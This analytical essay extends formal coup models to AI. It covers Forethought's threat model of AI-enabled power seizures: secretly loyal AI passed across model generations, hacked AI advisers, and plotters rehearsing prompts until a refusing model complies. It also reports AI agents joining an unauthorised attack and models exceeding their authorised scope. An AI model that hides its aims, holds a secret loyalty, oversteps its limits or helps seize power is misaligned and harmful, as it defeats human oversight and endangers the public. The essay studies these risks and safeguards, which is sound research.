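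Capozza starts from the opposite assumption, that coups "are launched, not drawn", because plotters wait until the odds justify the risk. He argues that if the success rate reflects the plotters' stakes and not the strength of the regimes they attack, it makes sense that the rate has stayed close to one half while attempts have become much rarer.

Suppose plotters watch a fragile regime and a solid one for 100 years each, and would gain as much from success as they would lose from failure. An attempt against the fragile regime would have a 50% chance of success in 10 of those years and a 20% chance in the other 90. An attempt against the solid regime would have a 50% chance in only 2 years and a 5% chance in the other 98. Plotters who choose when to act attempt a coup only when the chance is 50%. For comparison, the lower rows show plotters who act in ten randomly chosen years.

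| | Fragile regime | Solid regime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attempts, if plotters wait for even odds | 10 | 2 |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Attempts, if plotters ignore the odds | 10 | 10 |
| Success rate | 23% | 6% |

Baker and colleagues look for regime strength in the success rate of coups. This works only if plotters ignore the odds, because then the regimes differ only in their success rates. If plotters wait for good odds, the regimes differ only in the number of attempts.

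Now suppose that plotters do wait, and someone fits the simple model to the first two rows. The model has to explain the rarity of attempts on the solid regime by low benefits, because nothing else in it affects attempts. Low benefits imply a low success threshold, so to account for the equal success rates it must also make the solid regime slightly weaker, with a strength of about 0.23 compared with 0.27 for the fragile one. The benefits were identical by construction, and the only real difference was in strength. (All these figures are illustrative.)

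The same thing could have happened with income, growth, democracy and regime age. If rich states have few coups because plotters know the regimes are hard to overthrow, the fitted model will attribute the low number to coups there offering little benefit. The estimates still show which countries have fewer attempts, but they do not show why, which the structural model was built to explain.

### Do plotters really choose their moment?

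When Baker and colleagues make every country in their model more democratic, coup attempts fall by 7% while the success rate stays at about 44%. Both accounts can produce a stable success rate, so we can't use this result to choose between them.

Counterbalancing is a better test. If plotters waited for the same odds everywhere, a stronger palace guard should lead to fewer attempts but not change the success rate. Powell and De Bruin both found the reverse, with about as many attempts but fewer successes. We would expect this if plotters misjudge the guard or act before it is ready. Capozza's account could still fit the finding if plotters in those countries have more to gain and so accept worse odds, but that would need evidence.

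The success rate also exactly reflects risk and reward only if the odds change gradually. Suppose the plotters need a 50% chance of success before they will launch, and the president's death raises their chances overnight from 20% to 80%, so they launch at 80%. A regime prone to sudden crises would then have a higher success rate than one that decays slowly, even if the plotters in both have the same stakes. Plotters who are about to be arrested may have to launch at whatever odds they have.

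Even if Capozza is right, a forecaster has to decide which attempts to count before interpreting the success rate. With foiled plots included, the rate is 44.8%, which implies that plotters who launch exactly at break-even stand to gain 1.23 for every 1 they risk. Without foiled plots, the rate is 58.7% and the implied gain is 0.70. The second figure fits his argument better, since nobody launched the foiled plots, but it implies that plotters stand to gain less than they could lose, rather than more.

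Both papers are probably partly right. Plotters surely pay some attention to their chances and often misjudge them. A better structural model would let the decision to launch depend on both the expected chance of success and the benefit, and would estimate the weight plotters give to each. Such a model would be harder to identify, because researchers would need something that changed a regime's strength for reasons unrelated to the danger of a coup, and without changing the rewards of one. They could also compare attempts whose timing the plotters chose with attempts forced by an imminent arrest or dismissal. If Capozza is right, regime strength should affect the success rate much more among the forced attempts than among the others.

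### Who counts, and what happens to the losers

The two papers also differ on what makes an attack large. Baker and colleagues model a mass of citizens, though they say the model applies equally to officers or elites, and they treat popular revolts as the largest attacks. In Capozza's model, arms, command and proximity give a group the weight that decides a coup. Extra numbers add nothing, and he insists that a mass mob is not a small coup. If he is right, classing popular revolts as the largest attacks is the wrong way to measure size. Apart from its effect on what commanders expect of one another, a crowd of 100,000 may contribute less than the battalion stationed next to the palace.

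Capozza's other main subject is the purge. He argues that because the winners of a coup purge the losers, undecided officers rush to join instead of waiting for others to take the risks. A reputation for savagery therefore helps plotters up to a point. But purging also harms those who carry it out, and past that point a junta that everyone fears is no longer worth joining. In the extreme case the state becomes worthless, so nobody wants to seize it and the risk of a coup disappears.

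An example with invented numbers, which is not Capozza's own model, shows roughly how this could work through the success threshold, θ*. Let the prize b and the loss k both start at 1. Each unit of purge severity adds 1 to d, the penalty for standing aside from a winning coup, but purging also lowers the prize by a quarter of the severity squared. With no purge, θ* is 0.50. At a severity of 1, the prize is 0.75 and θ* is 0.64. At a severity of 2, θ* peaks at 0.67, but the prize is zero, so nobody has a reason to start a coup, although officers would still join one out of fear if someone else started it.

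Capozza also distinguishes indiscriminate terror by a regime, which topples it, from selective terror, which protects it. The threshold may explain why. If the regime punishes only officers who joined a failed coup, and doubles that punishment from 1 to 2, θ* falls from 0.50 to 0.33. If it instead leaves the punishment at 1 but also purges loyal officers, so that each can expect to lose 0.5 after a failed coup, an officer who joins that coup loses only 0.5 more than one who stays out, and θ* rises to 0.67. A forecaster who only counted purges would miss this difference.

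## Which veto players could AI replace, and who would control the replacements?

In every model so far, the actors who join, refuse or stand aside are people. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research institute Forethought, that seizing power has always required many people to cooperate, and that advanced AI could remove this requirement. Even a dictator needs soldiers to use force, civil servants to carry out his decisions and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these groups can refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems would no longer have to persuade them.

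They cover more than coups as Powell and Thyne define them. They include self-coups, which they call executive coups, and seizures by the head of an AI company, who is normally outside the state. The AI they consider is also far more capable than any that existed when they wrote. It surpasses top human experts at tasks such as hacking, strategy and weapons design, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers.

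### How plotters could manage without people

In the interview with AXRP, Davidson describes a tactic from Singh's book in which the plotters call the senior commanders together and announce that everyone in the room has agreed to a coup. If nobody objects, each commander takes the others' silence as support, which may make the claim true. But any of the commanders could speak up. Davidson thinks a US president who wanted the army's help with a self-coup would get very little, because American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. Robots would not necessarily resist in this way, and Davidson thinks it might be completely legal under current law to program them to follow the commander in chief.

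One of the three risk factors Forethought identifies is that leaders could obtain AI systems that are openly loyal to them alone. Its researchers don't expect this by default, since military and government systems will face a lot of scrutiny. But a head of state already has lawful authority over the army, which gives him a respectable reason to ask that its machines obey him, and a war could rush their deployment. It is also hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about the law. In one scenario, an army trains robots to follow both the law and the head of state but gives them no clear rule for when the two conflict. The robots then obey some illegal orders, even though nobody intended to make them personally loyal to him.

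AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company who had replaced his researchers with obedient AI systems could order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and each generation could do the same to its successor. If the army later bought systems descended from these, the state would appear to be guarded by many independent systems, but he would secretly control them all. When Forethought published its report in April 2025, researchers had already trained AI systems to hide their aims, but Forethought describes that deception as basic and easy to discover.

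The last is exclusive access to powerful AI. A few officials or executives with far better systems than anyone else could hack the state's machines, secretly build weapons, or out-plan their opponents. Secret weapons and better planning don't require the state to be automated, because the plotters bypass the veto players instead of replacing them.

The three can reinforce one another. For example, a company head with exclusive access to the best AI could insert hidden loyalties that outside auditors lack the tools to find.

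Plotters would not need to control every machine. Forethought notes that a few battalions have often been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. On the AXRP podcast, Davidson applies this to machines, arguing that if 10% of the systems are secretly loyal to the plotter and the other 90% do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% should be enough. Systems that do nothing when uncertain would reliably stay out of the way.

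### What AI does in the state today

AI can advise the person who holds a post, speed up that person's work, or replace the person. Only replacement directly removes someone who could refuse an order, but speeding up work can have a similar effect if it leads to dismissals. If an AI tool lets one analyst do the work of ten and the agency dismisses the other nine, it loses nine people who might have refused an order or told a journalist about it.

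**Force.** The best-documented case is Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has had a national security version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. By March 2026 Claude was deeply embedded in military systems and the Pentagon was using it to support the bombing of Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, which draws on the Washington Post. In Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, the military says that humans make the final decisions. If so, AI advised officers and sped up their work but did not replace the people who could refuse an order.

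AI could remove potential refusers sooner in policing and surveillance, because much of the work is reading and sorting information. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence but not for mass surveillance of Americans. The company argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they cannot fully use because they lack staff. Even if it replaces no existing staff, a government that uses AI to watch millions of people avoids recruiting thousands of watchers, any of whom could have refused.

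**Administration.** In August 2025 Anthropic and the US government's purchasing agency agreed to make Claude Gov available to all three branches. Staff could use such a system to draft or summarise documents without giving up their own power to refuse. In a small example of AI refusal inside the state that year, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that, once Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked promptly with its partners and the government to fix it. Nobody had to persuade the system to comply, as they might have to persuade a reluctant official.

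**Communications.** Plotters need a message that commanders believe, and an AI system could decide the outcome just by advising those commanders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most of the army's officers consult, and it tells those officers all at once that the coup has broad support. Every officer keeps his post and his power to refuse, but each now expects the others to join. The advice would work less well than a broadcast unless it became common knowledge among the officers.

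The 2025 agreement also covers the courts and the legislature, but using AI for research and drafting is very different from letting it cast votes. Plotters have little reason to replace judges or legislators with machines when they can ignore them or lock them out. In South Korea, a cordon of machines that followed orders exactly might have kept enough legislators outside to prevent the vote against martial law. Automating the security forces could therefore remove the legislature's veto even if every legislator were still human.

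### Four kinds of replacement

The effect of replacing a guard with a machine depends on whom the machine obeys. It may have a fixed controller, such as the president. It may obey anyone who obtains the credentials, meaning the passwords or keys that authorise commands. It may refuse unlawful orders from anybody, or it may act unpredictably. The table compares these four kinds of machine in two situations.

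| The machine | A leader attempts a self-coup | Officers attempt a coup against the leader |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Obeys a fixed controller (here, the leader) | Takes part | Resists if the leader orders it to |
| Obeys whoever holds the credentials | Takes part as long as the leader holds them | Changes sides if the officers obtain them |
| Refuses unlawful orders | Refuses to take part | Refuses to join, but may not resist |
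| Acts unpredictably | The leader cannot rely on it | Neither side can rely on it |

Forethought describes the military AI of 2025 as built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for staying within the law. This puts it in the first two rows. Like a presidential guard, such machines could protect a leader from his officers while making a self-coup much easier for him.

Machines that refuse unlawful orders are veto players only against seizures that need their active help. If officers storm the palace with their own troops, a machine that merely refuses to join does nothing to stop them. To veto that coup, it would have to resist without waiting for orders. Designers have good reason to avoid building such a machine, because if it fights on its own legal judgment, it could also attack a lawful government by mistake.

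The legal judgment is hard in any case. South Korea's Constitutional Court took four months to rule against Yoon, but a machine outside the Assembly would have had to decide the night he declared martial law. Forethought expects people to be reluctant to trust AI with such decisions, and warns that a leader could use AI to write justifications that persuade the machines. A narrower rule, such as never obstructing legislators on their way to a vote, would be easier to apply, but plotters could look for tactics it did not cover.

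There is some recent evidence of AI systems acting outside their instructions. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that about 700 of roughly 1,200 AI agents had joined an unauthorised attack. In September, OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Neither case involved a machine in a state post, and a system that oversteps its limits while pursuing a task may still refuse to help with a coup. But both make it harder to assume that the machines in the first three rows would behave as their designers intended.

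The METR case is also relevant to shared failure, in which many systems obey or refuse together because they run the same model or take the same instructions. Occasional unrelated faults are unlikely to have led 700 agents into one attack. But about 500 agents did not join, so a large group of AI agents does not always act together.

### Does automation add veto players?

A state that replaces soldiers with AI comes to depend on the companies that develop and host the systems, and on the people who maintain and audit them. Some of these companies and people could become veto players. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the best test so far of whether a developer can be one.

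In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the department had many other vendors who "would never hold any veto power" over it. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws.

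In August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority held that the law behind this second designation does not require the company to have had a bad motive, and the dissenting judge disagreed. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), expects the full court to take the case because it has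 reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

Anthropic had only a formal version of the veto Hegseth described. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. If a commander had used Claude Gov unlawfully, the company would probably have found out afterwards, if at all.

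A developer could gain a de facto veto by training refusals into a model before handing it over. The majority of the US appeals court that upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear something like this. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's observation that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude", and the court accepted the refusals at one agency as part of the evidence. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's worry about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important military operations.

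The judges were concerned about failed operations, but a model's ability to refuse orders also matters for coups. A model that can refuse an unlawful order may also refuse a lawful one by mistake, so governments have a reason to prefer models that never refuse, even if nobody in office is contemplating a self-coup. This makes the third kind of replacement less likely than its appeal in theory suggests, at least in armies.

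The dispute also weakens one of Forethought's reassurances, that governments cannot unilaterally alter the terms on which they buy AI, because a supplier's terms restrain a government only as long as it needs that supplier. The Pentagon did not technically alter Anthropic's terms, but it penalised the company for keeping them and could turn to other suppliers. Hegseth had already ordered the department in January 2026 to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

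A government can depend on an AI supplier for months. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Pentagon required Anthropic to keep providing Claude for up to six months while barring other contractors from using it. A coup is usually over in days, so a supplier that could switch off its systems would have had ample time to stop one. Anthropic could not switch off its systems. The government had first justified its designation of the company by claiming that Anthropic had backdoor access to its deployed models, but the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

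Forethought recommends that armies develop their AI with systems from several independent companies, so that no single company can plant a hidden loyalty throughout the army. But if any company's model will do, the army can replace a company that refuses, as Hegseth pointed out, so no company is a veto player. Each supplier has a veto only if plotters need all the suppliers at once, for example because one company's systems guard the palace, another's run the communications network, and neither can do the other's job.

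Other new veto players would have different powers. The Pentagon gets Claude Gov through partner companies' platforms, and a company that hosts a model on its own computers could cut off access, though not if the government runs the machines itself. Auditors can block a system before the army accepts it, especially if they can inspect its training data and internal workings, but they can do little on the night of a seizure. Maintainers may matter most, because a handful of technicians who can disable an automated palace guard or change its credentials would hold a real veto, and plotters would have to recruit, deceive or coerce them. Like officers in earlier coups, these technicians would have to guess what others will do. But there may be only ten of them where there were once a thousand guards, and plotters can approach ten people much more discreetly.

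A government could also create veto players deliberately. Forethought suggests that orders to military AI should pass through several officials or require approval from several senior ones, possibly with a veto for judges. This resembles counterbalancing, except that the rule would also bind the leader. The rule would protect against self-coups only if the leader could not rewrite the software or dismiss officials who refused.

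### Armies that replaced soldiers with tanks

Armies have replaced soldiers with machines before, and this did not lead to more coups. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) compared coup attempts from 1979 to 2019 with the number of armoured vehicles per 100 ground soldiers. More mechanized armies attempted fewer coups, even though tanks make it easier to take a capital.

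Coup attempts took place in 155 of the 6,153 country-years, or 2.5%. The predicted yearly risk falls from 3.5% at zero on the researchers' logarithmic index of mechanization to 1.8% at the 75th percentile and about 0.6% at the maximum. Leaving mechanization out also made the model worse at predicting attempts in data set aside for testing.

Choulis and colleagues explain the result with Singh's theory. Officers fear fighting within the army, which would be especially destructive between armoured units. Tanks also make it hard for plotters to present their success as certain. Armies usually keep tanks outside the capital, so they are easy to spot on the way in, and civilians can block them, as happened at the gates of Turkish bases in 2016. Senior officers know roughly how many vehicles each unit has, which makes it harder for plotters to bluff about their strength.

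Another possible explanation is that officers are content with an army that buys them modern equipment. The researchers control for military spending partly to account for this, but officers who like tanks will presumably be happier with tanks than with the same money spent on something else. Causation could also run the other way, because a ruler who trusts his army has less reason to deny it tanks.

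Even if the explanation is right, not much of it carries over to autonomous machines, which have no crew members who can each refuse orders, as a tank does. If machines fight machines, fewer soldiers die, so officers may fear a split in the army less. Machines that already guard the palace don't have to drive there past crowds. Officers can't count the machines that would obey a secret controller the way they can count tanks. The deterrent might survive if human commanders each controlled a large automated force, since a battle between them could wreck the capital, but it would disappear if one person controlled all the machines.

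The study also covers only attacks on the sitting executive, so it provides no evidence about self-coups. It does show that reducing the number of soldiers per weapon has not been enough to make coups more common. Davidson et al.'s argument depends on removing the crew entirely.

### Other objections to the 2025 argument

The argument depends on AI that may never exist. Forethought accepts that all three risk factors require much more capable systems than those of 2025, but says that many researchers and industry leaders think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. The argument may therefore be a good account of what could happen in a heavily automated state and still imply little risk next year, because no army has yet replaced its soldiers.

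Defenders will have AI too, and a legislature or loyal general with equally good systems could detect hacking, expose false claims of victory and plan a response. Forethought agrees that a small group would still struggle to take over a country if everyone had access to the same capabilities. Its argument depends on access becoming unequal, because training costs are rising, governments may centralise AI development, and the first company to automate its research could pull far ahead. Unequal access matters much less for open loyalty, however, because a president whose robots obey him does not need better AI than opponents who have no robots.

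The chain of hidden loyalties looks fragile because each generation of AI would have to pass the loyalty on intact and conceal it from every tester, and a single discovery could expose the whole scheme. Davidson and his co-authors reply that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, and that once AI does the research, few people may be left to notice. They also concede that detection methods will improve. Models that sometimes exceed their authorised scope may also fail to keep a secret, so hidden loyalty seems the least certain of the three risks, at least for now.

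Seizing a capital is easier than running a country. On AXRP, Davidson describes military rulers in Ghana who handed power back to a more democratic government because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with them. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people whose cooperation such rulers lacked. That would take far more automation than the coup itself, since it means replacing much of the workforce and not only the palace guard. There could be a long period in which automation makes it easy to seize power but the population can still force the new rulers out. Under the seven-day rule, a seizure that collapsed after a month would count as a success.

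## How do the models change when machines hold some of the posts?

No published model of a coup yet appears to place machines in the posts of officers or veto players. Two papers from 2026 come close, but one models an automated economy and the other an automated civil service.

Acemoglu, Gitmez and Shadmehr (2026), in *Automation and Repression*, put automation into a global game of revolt. A worker who stays at home keeps his wage, w. One who revolts gives up the wage and bears a cost c, and gains b if the revolt succeeds. With the same uniform belief as in the officers' game, the worker at the threshold is indifferent when (1 − θ*)b − c = w, so

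θ* = 1 − (w + c) / b.

Automation raises capital's share of income, and b grows with the return on the capital that rebels would seize. If b is 4, the wage w is 1.5 and c is 0.5, the threshold is 0.5. If automation then cuts w to 1 and raises b to 5, the threshold rises to 0.7.

A state that acts for the owners of capital can respond by limiting automation, redistributing income or repressing the workers. Redistribution costs more as automation advances, while the cost of repression is largely fixed, so Acemoglu and his co-authors find that automation and repression reinforce each other. In an extension that starts from a democracy, the growth of capital eventually leads its owners to back a coup. This result concerns the motive for a coup, because the army in the model is still human. The paper justifies the fixed cost of repression partly by the need for security forces willing to suppress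 protests. Automating those forces might strengthen the result, because machines would not have to be willing.

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models a leader who inherits a civil service that runs on AI and looks for harmful actions that its review process will approve. At each of N review points he can try M versions of a proposal. Each version has a probability ρ of passing and being harmful enough to matter, and a probability ψ of staying in force long enough. His chance of at least one success is

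1 − (1 − ρψ)^(M × N).

If ρ is 1%, ψ is one half, and the plotter can try 20 versions at each of 10 points, his chance of success is 63%. Limiting him to five versions per point lowers it to 22%. The formula is Peterson's, and the numbers are illustrations. Many of these actions would look lawful and would not count as a self-coup, but the formula is useful for the veto-player model because it shows how repeated requests raise a plotter's chance of success.

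Neither paper gives a probability for a coup in an automated state. The formulas below adapt the earlier models to automated posts, and all their numbers are illustrative.

### Machines that carry part of the coercive weight

Suppose machines hold a share α of the coercive weight and human officers hold the rest. The payoffs are the same as before, so an officer is indifferent when the coup's chance of success is k/(b + k). The officer at the threshold still treats every level of participation among the human officers as equally likely. We assume for now that everyone knows who controls the machines.

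If the plotters control them, the machines join whatever the officers do. When a fraction m of the officers joins, the total weight behind the coup is α + (1 − α)m. The regime falls if this is at least θ, so m has to be at least (θ − α)/(1 − α). Under the uniform belief, the chance of that is (1 − θ)/(1 − α). Setting this equal to k/(b + k) gives

θ* = 1 − (1 − α)k / (b + k).

If the defenders control the machines, the weight behind the coup is only (1 − α)m. The chance that this reaches θ is 1 − θ/(1 − α), and setting it equal to k/(b + k) gives

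θ* = (1 − α)b / (b + k).

The two thresholds always differ by α. With b = k and α = 0.4, the threshold moves from 0.5 to 0.7 if the plotters control the machines and to 0.3 if the defenders do. Whether automation helps or hinders a coup in this model therefore depends on who controls the machines.

The table applies both formulas to the invented regime used earlier, whose strength the forecaster puts at 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2.

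| Automated share (α) | θ* and chance of success, plotters in control | Chance that the machines alone are enough | θ* and chance of success, defenders in control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.5, 31% | – | 0.5, 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.6, 50% | 2% | 0.4, 16% |
| 0.4 | 0.7, 69% | 16% | 0.3, 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.8, 84% | 50% | 0.2, 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.9, 93% | 84% | 0.1, 1% |

Once α reaches θ, plotters who control the machines need no officers. They no longer have a coordination problem, so b and k stop mattering, and the government can't save itself by paying its officers better or threatening them with harsher punishment. At α = 0.4, the coup succeeds in 69 of every 100 cases, but the plotters can do without officers in only 16 of those. In the other 53, they still need human officers, who join because the machines have made success more likely.

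Forethought recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Keeping each controller's share below the regime's strength θ, a natural reading of this safeguard, is not enough. A controller with 40% of the weight can bring down a regime of strength 0.6, because the threshold below which regimes fall is then 0.7 and the officers supply the rest of the weight needed. With b = k, the controller's share would have to stay below 20% for that regime to be safe.

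The formulas treat the machines as a single large player, like the dominant commander in the global game. That is reasonable if they all run copies of one model and follow one controller. The threshold depends on the number of independent decisions rather than the number of machines, so it would go back to b/(b + k) if many people each controlled a few machines and weighed the odds as officers do.

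The machines may also split. If a fixed fraction a of them joins the plotters and the rest stay with the defenders, the threshold is

θ* = aα + (1 − α)b / (b + k).

With b = k, machines make a coup easier if more than half of them join. About 58% of METR's agents joined the attack. If machines split the same way and held 40% of the weight, the threshold would be 0.53.

Machines that do nothing for either side drop out of the contest. If the coup needs the same share of the weight that remains active, the threshold does not change. If machines held all the weight, Davidson's loyal 10% would be the entire active force.

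### What officers believe about the machines

A secret controller cannot count on officers to respond to machines they think are on the other side. Suppose again that α is 0.4 and b = k, and that officers must choose before they see what the machines do.

If the plotters secretly control the machines, officers who trust the government's control will join only when θ is below 0.3. But the machines alone can bring down a regime with θ up to 0.4, so the coup succeeds up to that point. If the government still controls the machines but a forged message convinces every officer that it doesn't, the officers join whenever θ is below 0.7. Because they hold only 60% of the weight, the coup succeeds for θ up to 0.6.

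| | Officers think the plotters control the machines | Officers think the government does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The plotters do** | up to 0.7, 69% | up to 0.4, 16% |
| **The government does** | up to 0.6, 50% | up to 0.3, 7% |

For these numbers, plotters gain more from a convincing lie that they control the machines than from controlling them secretly. The reverse is true once the machines hold more than half of the weight. Plotters who do control the machines have a strong reason to show it, and sending the machines out first would persuade officers that the coup will succeed, as the broadcast does in Singh's account. Secret control is therefore most useful to plotters who can reveal it at the right moment, or who control enough machines not to need the officers.

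A forgery helps plotters only if it shifts officers' estimates in one direction. Messages that just confuse officers increase the error in their private estimates (σ), which protects a regime with a reputation for strength, as the earlier calculation showed.

AI surveillance could also warn rulers of a plot before anyone moves, but *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, questions whether it tells them as much as they hope. The system learns from frightened people, whose behaviour is evasive and censored, and it both misses plotters and flags loyal people. Suppose 20 of 10,000 officers are plotting, and a system flags 90% of plotters and 2% of everyone else. It would flag 18 plotters and about 200 loyal officers. A ruler who arrests them all breaks up the plot, but he also carries out the kind of indiscriminate purge that makes the next coup more attractive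 to join.

### Replacing veto players

In the veto-player model, eight people who each independently acquiesce with probability 0.8 give the plotters a 17% chance of success. If machines replace four of them, the remaining four all acquiesce with probability 0.8⁴, or 0.41. The plotters' chance of success is then 0.41 multiplied by the probability that all four machines acquiesce.

| Who holds the other four posts | Chance that all eight acquiesce |
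| --- | --- |
| People who each acquiesce with probability 0.8 | 17% |
| Machines that each obey the plotters with probability 0.99, independently | 39% |
| One shared model that obeys with probability 0.99 | 41% |
| One shared model that refuses with probability 0.9 | 4% |
| Machines that each refuse with probability 0.9, independently | 0.004% |

Whether the machines share a model matters little if they almost always obey, but if they usually refuse, sharing one makes the plotters a thousand times more likely to succeed. Four machines that refuse independently stop the plotters unless all four fail at once, whereas four copies of one model fail together and so count as a single veto player. This is the main danger of shared failure, and testing each machine on its own would not reveal it, because each refuses 90% of the time whether or not they share a model.

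To be as good a safeguard, a shared model also has to refuse far more often than each of the people it replaces. The four humans each refuse 20% of the time, but at least one of them refuses 59% of the time, so one model in all four posts has to refuse 59% of the time. If it held all eight posts, it would have to refuse 83% of the time.

Armies probably wouldn't want even that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *'I'm afraid I can't do that'* argues that armies would reject weapons that refuse orders, because they want machines that extend their will. This is a prediction, and civilian agencies might choose differently, but it makes the rows with 99% obedience a better guess for military posts than those with 90% refusal.

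The refusal rate also depends on how often plotters can ask. A general who turns down a conspirator may have him arrested, so few conspirators ask twice. Plotters with access to a copy of the model could rehearse in private until they found a wording that worked, as in Peterson's formula. If each wording has an independent 10% chance of working, five tries give them a 41% chance of finding one that does. That raises the figure in the fourth row of the table from 4% back to 17%, the same as with eight humans. Ten tries raise it to 27%, and ten tries against each of four independent models would raise the figure in the last row from 0.004% to about 7%. Different wordings are unlikely to be fully independent, since a model may refuse all of them for the same reason. Even so, a forecaster should estimate how often the model refuses someone who can practise on it, which may be much less often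 than it refuses a single request.

Using several suppliers should help. If two different models each hold two of the four posts, and each independently refuses 90% of the time, the plotters' chance falls from 4% to 0.4%. But Peterson points out that AI systems often share tools, training data and safeguards, and that a trick discovered on one developer's model can work on another's. If a shared weakness determines both models' responses one time in ten, the chance rises to 0.8%.

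Peterson also suggests that such links make a large AI bureaucracy more dangerous than his formula implies. Whether they do depends on how many successes the leader needs. Suppose there are 20 review points and his chance at each is 5%. If one success is enough, his overall chance is 64% when the points are independent but only 5% when they all pass or block him together. If he needs five successes, it is 0.3% when they are independent and 5% when they move together. Shared failure therefore helps a leader who needs several successes but hurts one who needs only one, and most coups and self-coups seem closer to the first case. Peterson also worries that a trick learned at one point could raise the leader's chance at all the others.

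### Punishment, secrecy and speed

The loss from joining a failed coup, k, applies only to the remaining humans. Both threshold formulas multiply the payoffs by 1 − α, so automation weakens every incentive a government can offer its officers. If b = k at first, doubling k lowers the threshold by 0.17 in a fully human army, but by only 0.10 when machines hold 40% of the weight, whoever controls the machines. AI could also raise k by making it easier to identify afterwards who took part, but the increase would have less effect as the number of humans fell.

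Secrecy mostly affects whether a plot becomes an attempt. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies use their own systems internally, observes that traditional coups need many human conspirators and that a small group with highly advanced AI might not. Suppose each conspirator has an independent 5% chance of giving the plot away. A plot with 20 members then stays secret 36% of the time, and one with three members stays secret 86% of the time. If someone starts plotting in 5% of years, attempts occur in 1.8% of years when plots need 20 members and in 4.3% when they need three. Attempts would more than double even though people started plotting no more often.

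The machines could also leak plots. If the three plotters have to use an AI system that reports them half the time, only 43% of their plots stay secret, and attempts fall back to 2.1% of years. Logs that the plotters cannot delete would have a similar effect if someone outside the plot read them.

When a seizure happens quickly, people who would have refused may acquiesce by default because they have no time to act. South Korea's legislators needed time to reach the chamber and vote. In the earlier case, four obedient machines raised the plotters' chance to 39%. If the seizure happens so quickly that two of the four remaining humans cannot react, the chance rises to 61%. Forethought expects very advanced AI to do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in a day, which would help plotters prepare for whatever the defenders do. But vehicles and drones still have to travel, and defenders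 may have fast machines too. The seven-day rule also gives slower veto players a second chance. Speed should therefore increase the number of governments that fall in the first hours more than the number of successful coups.

### When would anyone launch an attempt?

The calculations so far mostly give the chance of success once an attempt is under way. Plotters who weigh the odds launch only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. If success would bring them a benefit B and failure a cost C, they launch when

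P(S | A) > C / (B + C).

*Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, uses an equivalent rule. In the model, an officer has a position under the ruler, would get a better one after a successful coup, and gets nothing if the coup fails. If we ignore the risk that protesters remove him along with the ruler, he attempts a coup when its chance of success exceeds the value of his present position divided by the value of the better one.

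With a rule like this, automation can greatly increase the number of attempts without much changing the success rate. Suppose the public estimate of a regime's strength varies from year to year around 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.1, while its true strength remains uncertain by 0.2. Plotters stand to gain as much as they could lose, so they wait for a year when the chance of success is at least 50%. Machines hold 20% of the coercive weight, and officers have b = k.

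| Who controls the machines | θ* | Years with an attempt | Success rate of attempts | Yearly chance of a successful coup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No machines | 0.5 | 2.3% | 57% | 1.3% |
| Plotters | 0.6 | 15.9% | 60% | 9.5% |
| Government | 0.4 | 0.1% | 56% | under 0.1% |

Attempts become seven times as common when the plotters control the machines, but the success rate rises by only three percentage points. Most of the new attempts take place in years when the odds would previously have been slightly too poor for plotters to try. The success rate would therefore barely show that machines were making coups easier.

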